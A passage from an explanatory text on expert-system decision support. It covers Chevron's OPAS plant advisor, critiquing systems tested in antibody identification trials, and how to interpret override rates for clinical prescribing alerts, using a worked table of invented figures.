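3. It combined the words into a pattern. For equipment that burns carbon off a catalyst, this might be low oxygen, acceptable carbon dioxide, acceptable carbon on the catalyst and high temperature.
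4. It searched its stored cases for advice that matched the pattern.
5. If the operator asked for the advice, it displayed instructions, and it could also give the reasons for them.

The screen showed each reading as a number and a word, with its limit and trend, so an operator could check the facts behind the advice without opening a separate explanation. If no stored case matched, OPAS reported that instead of offering the nearest one, a useful protection against brittleness.

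Operators could also edit the stored knowledge. If someone followed the advice and found a harmful side effect, they could add a warning for the next person. But a mistaken edit could mislead the next shift, so someone would still have to review the changes.

Chevron's reason for giving explanations differs from most of those in MYCIN's list. Touchstone and colleagues wanted operators to know why advice was right so that they could adjust it for exceptions. But Chevron also wanted different shifts to run the plant the same way, and these adjustments make its operation less uniform. OPAS was not yet formally in service when they described it, so their article is evidence of what the designers intended, not of how operators responded.

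### Critiquing the operator's own plan

In a critiquing system, the user proposes a diagnosis or plan and the system comments on it, reversing the usual order of a consultation. Woods considered this a promising way to support people without taking over, and cited ATTENDING, an early-1980s program that critiqued physicians' plans for managing patients. MYCIN offered an early form of this by comparing a physician's proposed treatment with its own.

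With suitable rules, the pump system could work as a critic:

1. The technician enters a plan: "Keep the pump at full load until morning."
2. The system applies its rules to the readings and finds that they call for a reduced load.
3. It comments on the difference: "High vibration and low output suggest a worn bearing. Running at full load may damage it further."
4. The technician changes the plan, or keeps it because of something the system doesn't know.

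The explanation can be short because it covers only the point of disagreement. It also shows what is wrong with the operator's own plan, which an ordinary trace does not. Operators have to think about the problem first, which makes it harder to follow the system passively.

A critic needs to know the user's plan, which an operator in a hurry may not want to type in. People may also cling to a plan once they have written it down. And a critic may give no warning when it makes the same mistake as the user. If the intake is blocked but the technician and the system both conclude that the bearing is worn, the system will find nothing to criticise, and the technician may take that as confirmation.

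#### Trials with antibody identification

Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues at Ohio State University tested critiquing on a blood laboratory task, in which technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood. A wrong identification can lead to a dangerous transfusion. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which the journal put online in 2020, reports a pilot study with 32 certified technologists that compared two roles for the computer. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves and the computer monitored and criticised their work.

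The technologists made 29% more errors when the computer completed parts of the task for them than when they used the critic. This fits the observation that active technicians did better with the troubleshooting system. It is also stronger evidence, because the two versions of the program required different amounts of work from the technologists, whereas Roth and colleagues' technicians differed in how they chose to work.

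*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of technologists, one using a critiquing system and one with no decision support. Across four cases, the group using the system had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005).

These results are among the most encouraging for operators because the trials measured mistakes rather than agreement. But the first trial changed who did the work, and the second changed whether people had any help at all, so neither isolates the effect of the critic's reasons. A critic that flagged errors without explaining them might have prevented some of the same mistakes.

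The overall misdiagnosis rate also doesn't show what happens when the critic is wrong. A critic with sound rules should reduce errors on the cases those rules cover. To find out whether technologists would resist a bad criticism, researchers need to look separately at cases where the system's knowledge is incomplete. Critiquing has an advantage in these cases because the technologist has already done the analysis and can compare the criticism with it.

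### Clinical alerts and what an override rate means

Many physicians now receive rule-based advice as alerts in their prescribing software. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, for example, could trigger a warning when a physician orders the drug for a child under eight, and the physician could then cancel the order or override the alert. The override rate, the percentage of alerts that physicians dismiss, is easy to calculate from a computer log. A high rate seems to show that physicians ignore good advice.

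Woods describes an analysis that treats an alarm system and a person as two decision-makers in series. The machine raises an alarm, and the person uses it as evidence together with other information. Even if the machine is good at detecting problems, its alarms quickly lose value as evidence when it is biased towards raising them.

For example, suppose that physicians write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. A hospital can set the same alert system to be strict or lenient about when it interrupts. These invented figures keep its ability to tell dangerous prescriptions from safe ones the same (d′ of about 2.5):

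| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions that cause an alert (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Safe prescriptions that cause an alert (of 980) | 49 | 196 |
| Total alerts | 65 | 215 |
| Alerts that are right | 25% | 9% |
| Override rate of a physician who makes no mistakes | 75% | 91% |

The lenient setting catches three more dangerous prescriptions but adds 147 false alerts. With this setting, a physician who judges every alert correctly overrides 91% of them. A physician who overrides 91% at random has the same override rate but dismisses about 17 of the 19 alerts that matter.

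An override rate therefore measures adherence, and a change in the rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the hospital adds a reason to each alert and overrides fall from 196 to 186. The reasons may have led physicians to cancel ten dangerous prescriptions they would otherwise have let through or, if they were already judging every alert correctly, to cancel ten safe ones. To tell which happened, someone has to review the patients' records and decide whether each override was appropriate.

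The content of the reason should matter too. "The record shows that this patient is 7 years old" gives the physician a fact to check, which may be wrong, while "Tetracycline is not recommended for this patient" does not.

Even a careful count of appropriate overrides would miss some of a system's effects on people's work. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that research on clinical decision support focuses too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, and questions whether explainable AI addresses problems that clinicians consider pressing. Reliance still matters whenever a wrong decision can hurt a patient. But Roth and colleagues' passive technicians went wrong before the system gave any final advice, and researchers would have to watch the diagnosis itself to see that.

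In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) report an anaesthesia experiment in a full-scale simulation. They used conversation analysis, which closely examines what people say to one another and when. This method can reveal details missing from a log of accepted and rejected advice, such as whether a team stops discussing other possible causes once a diagnosis appears on the screen.
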